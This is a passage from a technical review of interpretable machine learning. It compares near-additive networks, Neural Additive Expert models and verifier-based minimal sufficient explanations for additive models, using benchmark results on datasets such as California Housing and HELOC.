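A penalized network is only nearly additive. To make it exactly additive, Di Cecco assigns each first-layer unit to the feature whose weight matters most for the loss and sets the unit's other weights to zero. The second-layer units are grouped the same way, and training continues with the removed weights held at zero. On the California data, this gave an error of 0.395, compared with 0.388 for a NAM whose connections were fixed from the start. Shrinking each unit's weaker weights during training, without the penalty, gave 0.439 after the same pruning. Making the function nearly additive before cutting connections therefore worked better than shrinking the weights directly.

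Backfitting can also fit each curve with a network. Di Cecco first trained a small network on each feature separately to predict the house prices, then combined their outputs with fitted weights. This double-counted effects shared by correlated features, which led to an error of 0.499. Backfitting avoids the double counting. Its error fell below the NAM's after about 20 cycles and reached 0.380, with more hidden units per feature. *neuralGAM* extends backfitting to yes-or-no outcomes with an outer loop called local scoring. At each step, this loop approximates the outcome on the log-odds scale, weights the cases by how much information they carry, and runs backfitting on the result.

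A single dense network g can also supply all the curves:

F(x) = g(x̄) + Σᵢ [g(xᵢ, others at x̄) − g(x̄)],

where x̄ contains the average of each feature. F is additive whatever interactions g contains, because each term varies only one feature. Training adjusts g to make F accurate. With d features, each prediction takes d + 1 evaluations of the network. This shared network reached 0.376, perhaps because the curves have similar shapes that it can learn once and reuse.

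The last method, which Di Cecco calls TEAM, averages several sets of boosted stumps, which are decision trees that each split once and so use a single feature. It uses no neural network. The table gives mean squared errors on four of the six datasets.

| Model | California Housing | Red wine | Concrete | Daily bike rentals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense network | 0.282 | 0.534 | 64.2 | 0.373 |
| Penalized network, λ = 1 | 0.328 | 0.448 | 70.4 | 0.377 |
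| NAM | 0.388 | 0.500 | 80.1 | 0.478 |
| Backfitting | 0.380 | 0.418 | 48.0 | 0.399 |
| Shared network | 0.376 | 0.441 | 51.9 | 0.419 |
| Boosted stumps | 0.338 | 0.412 | 32.3 | 0.425 |

The best exactly additive model beat the dense network on three of the six datasets. On concrete, boosted stumps halved the error, but this does not show that additivity was responsible, because the strength of concrete changes sharply with its age and water content, which suits trees, and the comparison includes no trees that can form interactions. The penalty made the dense network slightly worse on concrete. Chance also affects the results. The dense network's error on wine is 0.534 over the three runs in this table, but it was 0.480 over the ten runs described above.

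The methods mostly learned the same curves where the California data were dense, and disagreed where the data were sparse. The average numbers of rooms and bedrooms are strongly correlated, so even when the methods agree, it is unclear how to divide an effect between these two features.

Di Cecco describes three failures that others could easily repeat:

- After pruning, the optimizer's memory of earlier gradients moved removed weights away from zero. The deviation from additivity grew from about 10⁻⁶ to 0.03 while accuracy still looked normal. Resetting these weights to zero after every step solved the problem.
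- When nothing limited how many units each feature could receive, one feature took almost all of them, and the model lost income, latitude and longitude. A minimum and maximum number of units per feature prevented this.
- Backfitting one curve at a time in the shared network seemed to work for about 15 cycles, but by cycle 40 the error exceeded 1,000. Each update changed all the other curves as well. Training all the curves together was stable.

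All of these results come from one author, who used tables with at most 13 features and networks with at most two hidden layers of 64 units. The near-additive network was also not especially accurate. Its error of 0.328 on the California data corresponds to a root-mean-square error of 0.573, while exactly additive NAMs trained by other groups reached 0.562 to 0.572. The data splits differ, but better training could apparently reduce the error as much as allowing a little interaction did here.

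The penalty limits the total amount of interaction but not its order. At a moderate λ, the network can contain many small interactions of every order, which nobody can list or plot. In the pairwise models of Kishimoto and colleagues, by contrast, the analyst sets the number of pair terms before training, and setting it to zero gives a purely additive model. Di Cecco proposes a version of the penalty that exempts interactions within chosen blocks of features, such as latitude and longitude, but has not tested it.

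### Neural Additive Experts

A Neural Additive Expert model (NAE) gives each feature its own small network, as a NAM does, but each network has several outputs, called experts. Each expert is a candidate for the feature's contribution. A gate assigns the experts positive weights that sum to 1, and the feature's contribution is the weighted average of its experts. The prediction is a constant plus the contributions of all the features.

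The gate lets features interact. For each expert, it adds up one score from every feature, and a softmax turns the totals into weights, so the contribution of longitude can depend on latitude. For example, when x₂ is between −1 and 1, the model can represent the product x₁x₂ with only two experts for x₁, which return 2x₁ and −2x₁.

| x₂ | Weight on 2x₁ | Weight on −2x₁ | Contribution of x₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
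| −1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | −x₁ |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | x₁ |

Xiong and colleagues prove that an NAE with one expert per feature can represent any additive model. With enough experts, it can also approximate any model with pair terms as closely as desired. The proof approximates each pair term by a sum of products, u(xᵢ)v(xⱼ), and uses two experts for each product, as in the table. This can require many experts, but the main experiments use four per feature, so the theorem does not show what those models can represent. The gate can also create interactions among three or more features, because it combines the scores of every feature.

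To limit interactions, training penalizes the squared differences between each feature's experts and their average, with weight λ. If all of a feature's experts agree, the gate has no effect and the feature contributes a single curve. A third theorem states that, as λ rises, a measure of additivity never falls and approaches 1. The appendix proves only the weaker result that disagreement between experts never rises with λ and approaches zero on the training cases. The additivity measure rose steadily in the experiments, but the proof does not show that it always will.

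That measure is the share of the variance in a feature's contribution that the feature's own value accounts for, averaged over the features. The table shows this measure and the root-mean-square error for the California data.

| λ | Additivity | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.522 | 0.451 |
| 0.1 | 0.562 | 0.451 |
| 1 | 0.639 | 0.458 |
| 10 | 0.897 | 0.515 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.582 |

At the default λ of 0.1, the NAE's error on house prices was 0.451, compared with 0.572 for a NAM, 0.476 for the best pairwise model and 0.443 for unrestricted boosted trees. The NAE also came close to unrestricted models at predicting the release years of songs. Its AUC was 0.017 above the NAM's on income data and at most 0.013 above it on the other three classification datasets. When Xiong and colleagues restricted each feature's gate to that feature alone, the error on house prices rose to 0.553, so most of the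 improvement over the NAM came from interactions.

The default model is far from additive, however. Its additivity of 0.56 means that other features account for nearly half of the variance in an average feature's contribution. The measure can also overstate additivity when features are correlated. If two features always have equal values, a contribution that depends on the second is fully predictable from the first and counts as additive. The effect of a given λ also depends on the number of experts. At λ = 10, the error was 0.507 with four experts and 0.451 with 16.

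An NAE is slower to train than a NAM but scales better than a neural model that includes every feature pair. With 512 features, training took 174 seconds for the NAE, 66 for the NAM and 1,004 for an EBM with pairs. The neural model with all pairs took more than an hour with only 256 features.

### What a band of effects means

For each feature, Xiong and colleagues plot a band between the lowest and highest expert outputs. The feature's contribution is a weighted average of these outputs, so it stays inside the band whatever the other features are, even in combinations that never occurred in training. Dots show the actual contributions in the data. In a model of house prices, for instance, the band for longitude is wide between −120 and −119, and most districts lie near its lower edge. A second plot shows that the contribution at these longitudes varies with latitude and is higher near the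 coast.

The band limits how far the other features can move a contribution in this model. It is not a confidence interval, and it differs from the Bayesian bands described earlier, which show uncertainty about the curve. A narrow band can therefore surround a badly estimated curve. The band can also be wider than the actual range of contributions. For x₁x₂, it runs from −2 to 2 at x₁ = 1, but the contribution stays between −1 and 1 because a softmax never gives one expert all the weight.

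Xiong and colleagues argue that an NAE is easier to read than a pairwise model because it needs one plot per feature instead of one per pair. This comparison leaves out the gate, which has a separate set of weights for every pair of features. A reader can calculate a GA2M's prediction from its plots, but an NAE's plots give only a range. The division of contributions between features is also partly arbitrary. The product x₁x₂ could equally be assigned to x₂, and then x₁ would have a flat curve with no band.

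### A small interaction or a jagged curve

Di Cecco argues that a model with a small, measured amount of interaction can be easier to interpret than an exactly additive one, because without interactions the model's curves have to absorb the missing complexity and can become too jagged to read. Di Cecco cites the ExU units, which Agarwal and colleagues designed for jumpy curves, and Kolmogorov and Arnold's theorem that sums and compositions of one-variable functions can represent every continuous function of several variables. These one-variable functions can be extremely irregular, so building a model only from them does not by itself make it readable.

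The premise is true, but the evidence that additivity causes jagged curves is weak. The theorem relies on applying further functions to sums, which an additive model cannot do. If the features are independent, the best additive curve for each feature is its effect averaged over the values of the others, and averaging usually makes a curve smoother. For example, if x₁ and x₂ are independent and centred on zero, the best additive approximation to x₁x₂ is two flat lines. The jumps that Agarwal and colleagues found in medical data probably came from treatment thresholds and filled-in missing values, not from suppressed interactions. In Di Cecco's own plots, the network without a penalty produced the most irregular curves for latitude and longitude.

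Accuracy is a better reason to allow some interaction. Raising λ from 0 to 1 in the NAE narrowed the bands and barely increased the error, whereas full additivity raised the error from 0.451 to 0.582. The bands also give users a reliable limit on the remaining interaction. An average Q² does not, because a low average can hide a large interaction in a few cases. Adding up the midpoints of all the bands gives an exactly additive model, and the NAE's prediction can differ from it by at most half the total width of the bands at that input. If this total is small compared with the differences that matter for a decision, a reader can safely treat the model as additive. If it is large, the reader needs to know which features interact, and a pairwise model with a few heat maps shows this more directly.

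## What limited interaction buys: explanations with proofs

Limiting interactions can also make it possible to prove properties of a prediction. The bands of a Neural Additive Expert model are a simple example. Other researchers want to prove that a few features determine a prediction, whatever values the other features take.

### Sufficient explanations

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, imagine a journal that uses a machine-learning system to accept or reject papers. When an author asks why the system rejected a paper, the editor answers that the paper has more than 10 pages and a font smaller than 11 points, and that the system rejects every such paper regardless of content. The page count and font size form a sufficient explanation. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at their current values guarantees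 the same predicted class, however the other features vary within a stated range. The range can include every possible value or only small changes.

Scores based on masking give no such guarantee, because a single exceptional combination may not affect them at all.

The set of all features is always sufficient but explains nothing, so researchers look for small sets. A sufficient set is subset-minimal if removing any one of its features makes it insufficient. It is cardinally minimal if no sufficient set has fewer features. A subset-minimal set can be much larger than the smallest sufficient set, as an example below shows.

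### Why the smallest set is hard to find

A network verifier can prove that a set of features is sufficient. Given a network, a range for each input and a claim about the output, it searches for either a proof that the claim holds for all inputs in those ranges or a counterexample. Testing individual inputs can't prove sufficiency, because a continuous feature has infinitely many values.

Verifiers such as α,β-CROWN carry bounds through the network layer by layer, and these bounds can be loose. For example, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) equals |x|. If x lies between −1 and 1, each ReLU lies between 0 and 1, so the simplest bounds allow a sum of up to 2, although the true maximum is 1. Splitting the range at zero gives the right answer, because one of the ReLUs is 0 in each half. A network with many ReLUs may need many splits. Verification is NP-hard, and every known algorithm takes exponential time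 in the worst case.

An analyst with a verifier can start from the full set of features and try to release them one at a time, keeping each release that the verifier proves safe. This greedy method takes one query per feature and ends with a subset-minimal set, but the result depends on the order in which the features are tried.

Finding the smallest set is harder. The number of sets doubles with every extra feature, and checking even one is a verification problem. Barceló and colleagues prove that for ReLU networks the task is complete for the complexity class Σ₂ᴾ. A problem in this class is to decide whether some choice works against every possible response. Here the choice is a set of features, and the responses are the values the other features could take. Under standard assumptions, an analyst could need exponentially many verification queries, even if each were answered instantly.

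For a linear model with yes-or-no features, by contrast, ranking the features and taking the top few is enough. Barceló and colleagues use such differences to compare how interpretable different types of model are, but they don't claim that this is the right notion of interpretability for people.

### Adding up the worst cases

Ranking also works for additive models. Suppose a NAM approves a loan when its score is at least zero. Its constant is −0.5, and one applicant has the following contributions.

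| Feature | Contribution now | Lowest contribution in the range | Possible drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 1.9 | −0.9 | 2.8 |
| Payment history | 0.8 | −0.4 | 1.2 |
| Debt | 0.6 | −0.4 | 1.0 |
| Age of accounts | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0.7 |

The score is 3.0, so the model approves the loan with a margin of 3.0. Because the features do not interact, freeing several of them lowers the score, in the worst case, by the sum of their separate drops. A set is therefore sufficient exactly when the drops of the features outside it add up to at most 3.0.

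To find the smallest set, the analyst fixes the features with the largest drops first. Fixing only income leaves drops of 1.2 + 1.0 + 0.7 = 2.9, which is within the margin, so income alone is a sufficient explanation. Fixing nothing would allow a drop of 5.7.

The greedy method can do much worse. If it starts with income, it releases that feature, because 2.8 is less than 3.0. It then can't release anything else, since even the age of accounts would bring the total to 3.5. The resulting set is subset-minimal, but it has three features when one would have been enough.

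Ranking features by drop always finds a smallest sufficient set. If a sufficient set includes a feature with a small drop and leaves out one with a larger drop, swapping the two can only reduce the total possible fall, so the set stays sufficient. The heights of the curves at the applicant's values are not enough to rank the features. For example, the age of accounts contributes only 0.2 to the applicant's score, but changing it could lower the score by 0.7.

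### The algorithm for neural additive models

Each curve in a NAM is a neural network, so its lowest point is not known in advance. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) uses a verifier to approximate it. The method starts with rough limits on each feature's lowest contribution and queries the verifier on whether the curve stays above their midpoint throughout the range. Each query halves the gap between the limits. The search stops as soon as the intervals of possible drops no longer overlap, because the ranking needs only the order of the drops. In the example, it would be enough to know that one drop is between 1.1 and 1.3 and another is between 0.9 and 1.05. In practice, three queries per feature were often enough.

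The second stage finds how many of the top-ranked features must stay fixed. If some number is enough, any larger number is too, so the algorithm can search by repeatedly halving the list. With 20 features this takes about five queries to the whole model. The researchers describe the total number of queries as logarithmic, but this assumes a separate processor for each feature in the first stage.

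They compared the algorithm with two greedy searches, one that released the features in a fixed order and one that started with the features the model was least sensitive to. HELOC is a dataset of applicants for home-equity credit lines.

| | Breast cancer | Credit | HELOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features in the data | 30 | 20 | 23 |
| Explanation size, new algorithm | 4.0 | 3.8 | 5.6 |
| Greedy, fixed order | 16.6 | 12.4 | 15.6 |
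| Greedy, by sensitivity | 16.3 | 3.8 | 9.5 |
| Seconds, new algorithm | 36 | 133 | 318 |
| Greedy, fixed order | 635 | 474 | 146 |
| Greedy, by sensitivity | 637 | 408 | 250 |

The new algorithm found smaller sets on average, but on the credit data the greedy search found sets of nearly minimum size when it tried features in a sensible order. On HELOC the new algorithm was the slowest of the three methods. The greedy searches on the breast cancer data took slightly longer on average than the 600-second time limit, so many of them probably stopped before releasing every feature they could. Each average comes from only 50 cases.

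Bassan and colleagues also replaced each verification query with 1,000 evenly spaced samples. This took less than 7 seconds per case and gave smaller sets, but the verifier confirmed only 31% of them as sufficient on the credit data and 25% on HELOC. This may be partly because 1,000 samples of several features together rarely include every feature's worst value at once. Sampling each curve separately and adding up the lowest points should come much closer to the true worst case, but it still wouldn't prove that a set is sufficient.

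### Which questions stay hard for additive models

A smallest sufficient set is only one kind of explanation. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) works out how hard several kinds are to compute for additive models. In the table, "easy" means the time grows only polynomially with the size of the model. The second column is for features with a short list of possible values.

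| Question | NAM, few values per feature | NAM, continuous features | Dense network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this set sufficient? | easy | hard | hard |
| What is the smallest sufficient set? | easy | hard | harder |
| What is the fewest features whose change could flip the class? | easy | hard | hard |
| Can this feature ever change the class? | hard | hard | hard |
| What share of the possible inputs keeps the class? | hard | hard | hard |
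| What are the Shapley values of the class? | hard | hard | hard |
| What are the Shapley values of the score? | easy | hard | hard |

When each feature has few values, a computer can check every point on each curve. Continuous features are hard because even a network with one input can be very complicated. ReLUs can extract the binary digits of a number, so a single input can encode the truth values of many logical variables, and finding the curve's lowest point can amount to solving a logic puzzle. Trained curves are unlikely to be this complicated. Cubic splines, which older additive models use, avoid the problem because a formula gives their lowest points.

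It can be hard to tell whether a feature of an additive model ever changes the class. Suppose one feature can add one point to the score, and each of the others adds either nothing or some fixed whole number of points. The first feature matters only if some combination of the others falls exactly one point short of the threshold, and finding such a combination is a classic hard problem. If none exists, the feature never affects a decision, even though its curve isn't flat.

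The two kinds of Shapley value differ for a related reason. The Shapley values of a NAM's score are the heights of its centred curves, as shown earlier. But turning the score into a class applies a threshold to the sum, which makes the features interact.

Bassan and colleagues suggest two remedies. The first is to divide each feature's range into bins, as many additive models already do, so that each feature takes only a few values and the model moves into the easier column. The second is to round the weights. If the features have few values, this helps with two of the remaining hard questions, the share of inputs that keep the class and the Shapley values of the class.

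### Interactions bring the difficulty back

Ranking fails once features interact. Suppose a term for two features adds 2 to the score unless both change, in which case it subtracts 2. Releasing either feature alone cannot lower the score, but releasing both can lower it by 4. Each feature's drop therefore depends on whether the other is released, so there is no single drop to rank it by.

*Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) states that finding the smallest sufficient set is again Σ₂ᴾ-hard if each term may combine up to some fixed number of features. Limiting the order of the interactions would then not by itself make the problem easier than for a dense network. The proof turns a list of logical rules into an additive model. Each rule, such as "A and not B", becomes a term that adds 1 when the rule holds, and the constant is −½, so the score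 is positive exactly when at least one rule holds. A smallest sufficient explanation is then a shortest list of facts that guarantees at least one rule holds, and finding one is known to be Σ₂ᴾ-hard in general. The theorem does not specify the number of features per term, so it leaves open whether the problem is this hard when terms combine at most two features.

The proof also has a gap, because it allows each rule only a fixed number of conditions but requires one rule to mention every variable. Together, these requirements would limit the number of variables and make the problem easy. The gap looks repairable, since single-feature terms can represent the long rule. With n variables, each condition of the long rule that holds adds one point, each short rule that holds adds n + 1, and the threshold lies just below n. The proof would then have to show that the problem is still hard when only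 one rule is long.

### Letting each term choose its own values

Refaeli and colleagues offer two ways around the difficulty. One is to require a stronger guarantee that is easier to check. They illustrate it with three features that are each 0 or 1 and a score made of two terms, one that depends on x₁ and x₂ and another that depends on x₂ and x₃. The input is (1, 0, 1), and the proposed explanation fixes x₁ and x₃, leaving only x₂ free.

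| x₂ in the first term | x₂ in the second term | First term | Second term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | −2 | −2 | −4 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 |

Only the first two rows can occur, and the score is positive in both, so x₁ and x₃ are sufficient. Strong sufficiency treats each term as if it had its own copy of x₂, so it requires a positive score in all four rows. The score in the third row is not positive, so x₁ and x₃ are not strongly sufficient. Every strongly sufficient set is also sufficient in the ordinary sense, but it may contain more features than necessary.

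Because interactions are limited, the algorithm can examine each term alone. A pair term has four possible sets of free features, and the verifier computes upper and lower limits on the worst loss for each. A set of features is strongly sufficient exactly when the losses of all the terms add up to at most the margin. A standard optimization program then searches for the smallest such set, once using the upper limits and once using the lower limits. If both runs give the same size, the set found with the upper limits is a smallest one. Otherwise the verifier narrows the limits and the program runs again. The number of rounds grows at most linearly with the size of the model, although each verifier query and each optimization is NP-hard.

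### Splitting the model into separate blocks

The other approach applies when the interactions form small groups. Refaeli and colleagues merge terms into one block if they share a feature, either directly or through a chain of other terms, as Chen and Ye do to form their groves.

No feature belongs to two blocks, so private copies no longer make a difference, and the same algorithm finds a truly smallest sufficient set. In the three-feature example, the merged function equals 1 whether x₂ is 0 or 1, so fixing x₁ and x₃ is enough again. The amount of computation depends on the size of the largest block. A block of four features has 16 possible sets of free features to bound, and a block of ten has 1,024.

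### Tests on nine datasets

Refaeli and colleagues trained models with pair terms on nine tabular datasets. For the results below, they also kept the merged blocks small. Sizes are average percentages of the features, and the last column gives the average time of the faster greedy search.

| Data | Features | Smallest set | Greedy, fixed order | Greedy, by sensitivity | Seconds, smallest set | Seconds, faster greedy |
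|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 14 | 19.5 | 25.7 | 23.7 | 867 | 1,070 |
| Bike Sharing | 12 | 23.5 | 29.1 | 32.7 | 243 | 582 |
| Breast cancer | 30 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 46 | 166 |
| California Housing | 8 | 15.7 | 16.9 | 15.8 | 50 | 10 |
| COMPAS | 13 | 19.7 | 31.5 | 23.7 | 40 | 168 |
| Diabetes | 8 | 8.8 | 11.6 | 9.7 | 69 | 59 |
| German credit | 20 | 31.3 | 66.3 | 54.8 | 216 | 1,620 |
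| Heart disease | 13 | 18.9 | 24.5 | 24.9 | 183 | 921 |
| HELOC | 22 | 21.1 | 55.2 | 62.3 | 710 | 2,991 |

The difference was largest on HELOC, where the smallest set had between four and five features on average and the fixed-order greedy search returned about twelve. On breast cancer, California Housing and diabetes, the greedy search by sensitivity found sets nearly as small. The HELOC gap probably overstates the advantage. The greedy searches took almost an hour on average and the time limit appears to have been an hour, so many must have stopped before dropping every unneeded feature.

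Under strong sufficiency, with all pairs allowed to interact, the new method was fastest on eight of the nine tables but gave the smallest sets on only four. On HELOC its sets averaged 38% of the features, compared with 72% for the fixed-order greedy search, but both methods finished on only 70 of the 2,000 cases. VeriX+, a stronger competing method, tries to release whole groups of features at once. On the Adult data its sets were almost the same size as the new method's (25.5% compared with 25.7%), but it solved fewer cases and its median time was 332 seconds, compared with 18 for the new method.

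On California Housing, the strongly sufficient sets averaged 1.57 features, compared with an average of 1.26 for the true minimum found by exhaustive search. With only eight features, the exhaustive search took about as long as the new method. But the exhaustive search solved only 14 of 61 cases for heart disease and none of the 200 for German credit, so the new algorithms matter mainly for datasets with more features.

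On the California data, a purely additive model classified 86.2% of districts correctly, and its explanations took 6 seconds on average. The model with small blocks classified 87.8% correctly and took 50 seconds per explanation, and the model with all pairs classified 88.9% correctly and took 72 seconds. Adding interactions can shorten or lengthen explanations. On COMPAS, explanations averaged 2.6 features for the model with small blocks and 3.7 for the purely additive one, but on bicycle rentals the additive model's explanations had fewer features.

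Larger interactions soon become impractical. On bicycle rental data, raising the interaction order from 2 to 4 increased accuracy from 91.6% to 93.0%, but at order 4 the method produced a usable explanation within an hour in only 32% of cases.

The small blocks in these tests were a design choice. To see whether small blocks also arise from data, Refaeli and colleagues used Enouen and Liu's search to select interactions in two tables. The largest blocks had only three or four features. The resulting models misclassified four more of 154 diabetes cases than a dense network did, and two more of 61 heart disease cases. Tables with more features would be a harder test, since a few overlapping pairs can link most of the features into one block.

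### What a small set tells the user

The guarantees hold only within the chosen range, which for continuous features in the nine tests was 0.1 standard deviations either side of the present value. When continuous features in the heart disease data could take any value seen in training, the average strongly sufficient set grew from 29% to 61% of the features, or about eight of 13, so the explanation left out little. The range also includes combinations of values that never occur, and covering them can add features that no real case would require.

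A narrow range creates the opposite problem. The exhaustive search on the diabetes data found an average minimum of 0.62 features, so for many patients the smallest set must have been empty. For those patients, no permitted change could alter the prediction. That stability is useful to know about, but it doesn't explain why the model made the prediction.

In one case, the method certified a prediction of no heart disease with five features: the type of chest pain, the resting ECG, angina during exercise, the slope of an ECG segment and a thalassemia test. A greedy search returned eight features. All five features are categorical, which suggests that the experiment let categories change freely but let measurements such as heart rate change only slightly. A doctor would be wrong to read the list as the five most important facts about the patient.

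There can also be several smallest sets, and the algorithm returns only one. A doctor might prefer a slightly larger set of measurements that are easier to check. Refaeli and colleagues did not test whether people find the smaller sets more useful.

A rejected loan applicant probably wants to know what would have to change for the model to approve the loan, and sufficient explanations don't show that. With small separate blocks, the same method can also find the fewest features that could flip the prediction if changed. It can't do this reliably under strong sufficiency, because the change it finds might give one feature two different values at once.

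All these methods depend on verifiers, which can't yet handle the largest networks. The methods suit models of the size used for tabular data, with small sub-networks and few features per block. The proofs also cover only how the model reaches its predictions. If a NAM has learned that asthma lowers the risk of death from pneumonia, a verifier can prove that a prediction follows from the patient's asthma, but the prediction will still be wrong.
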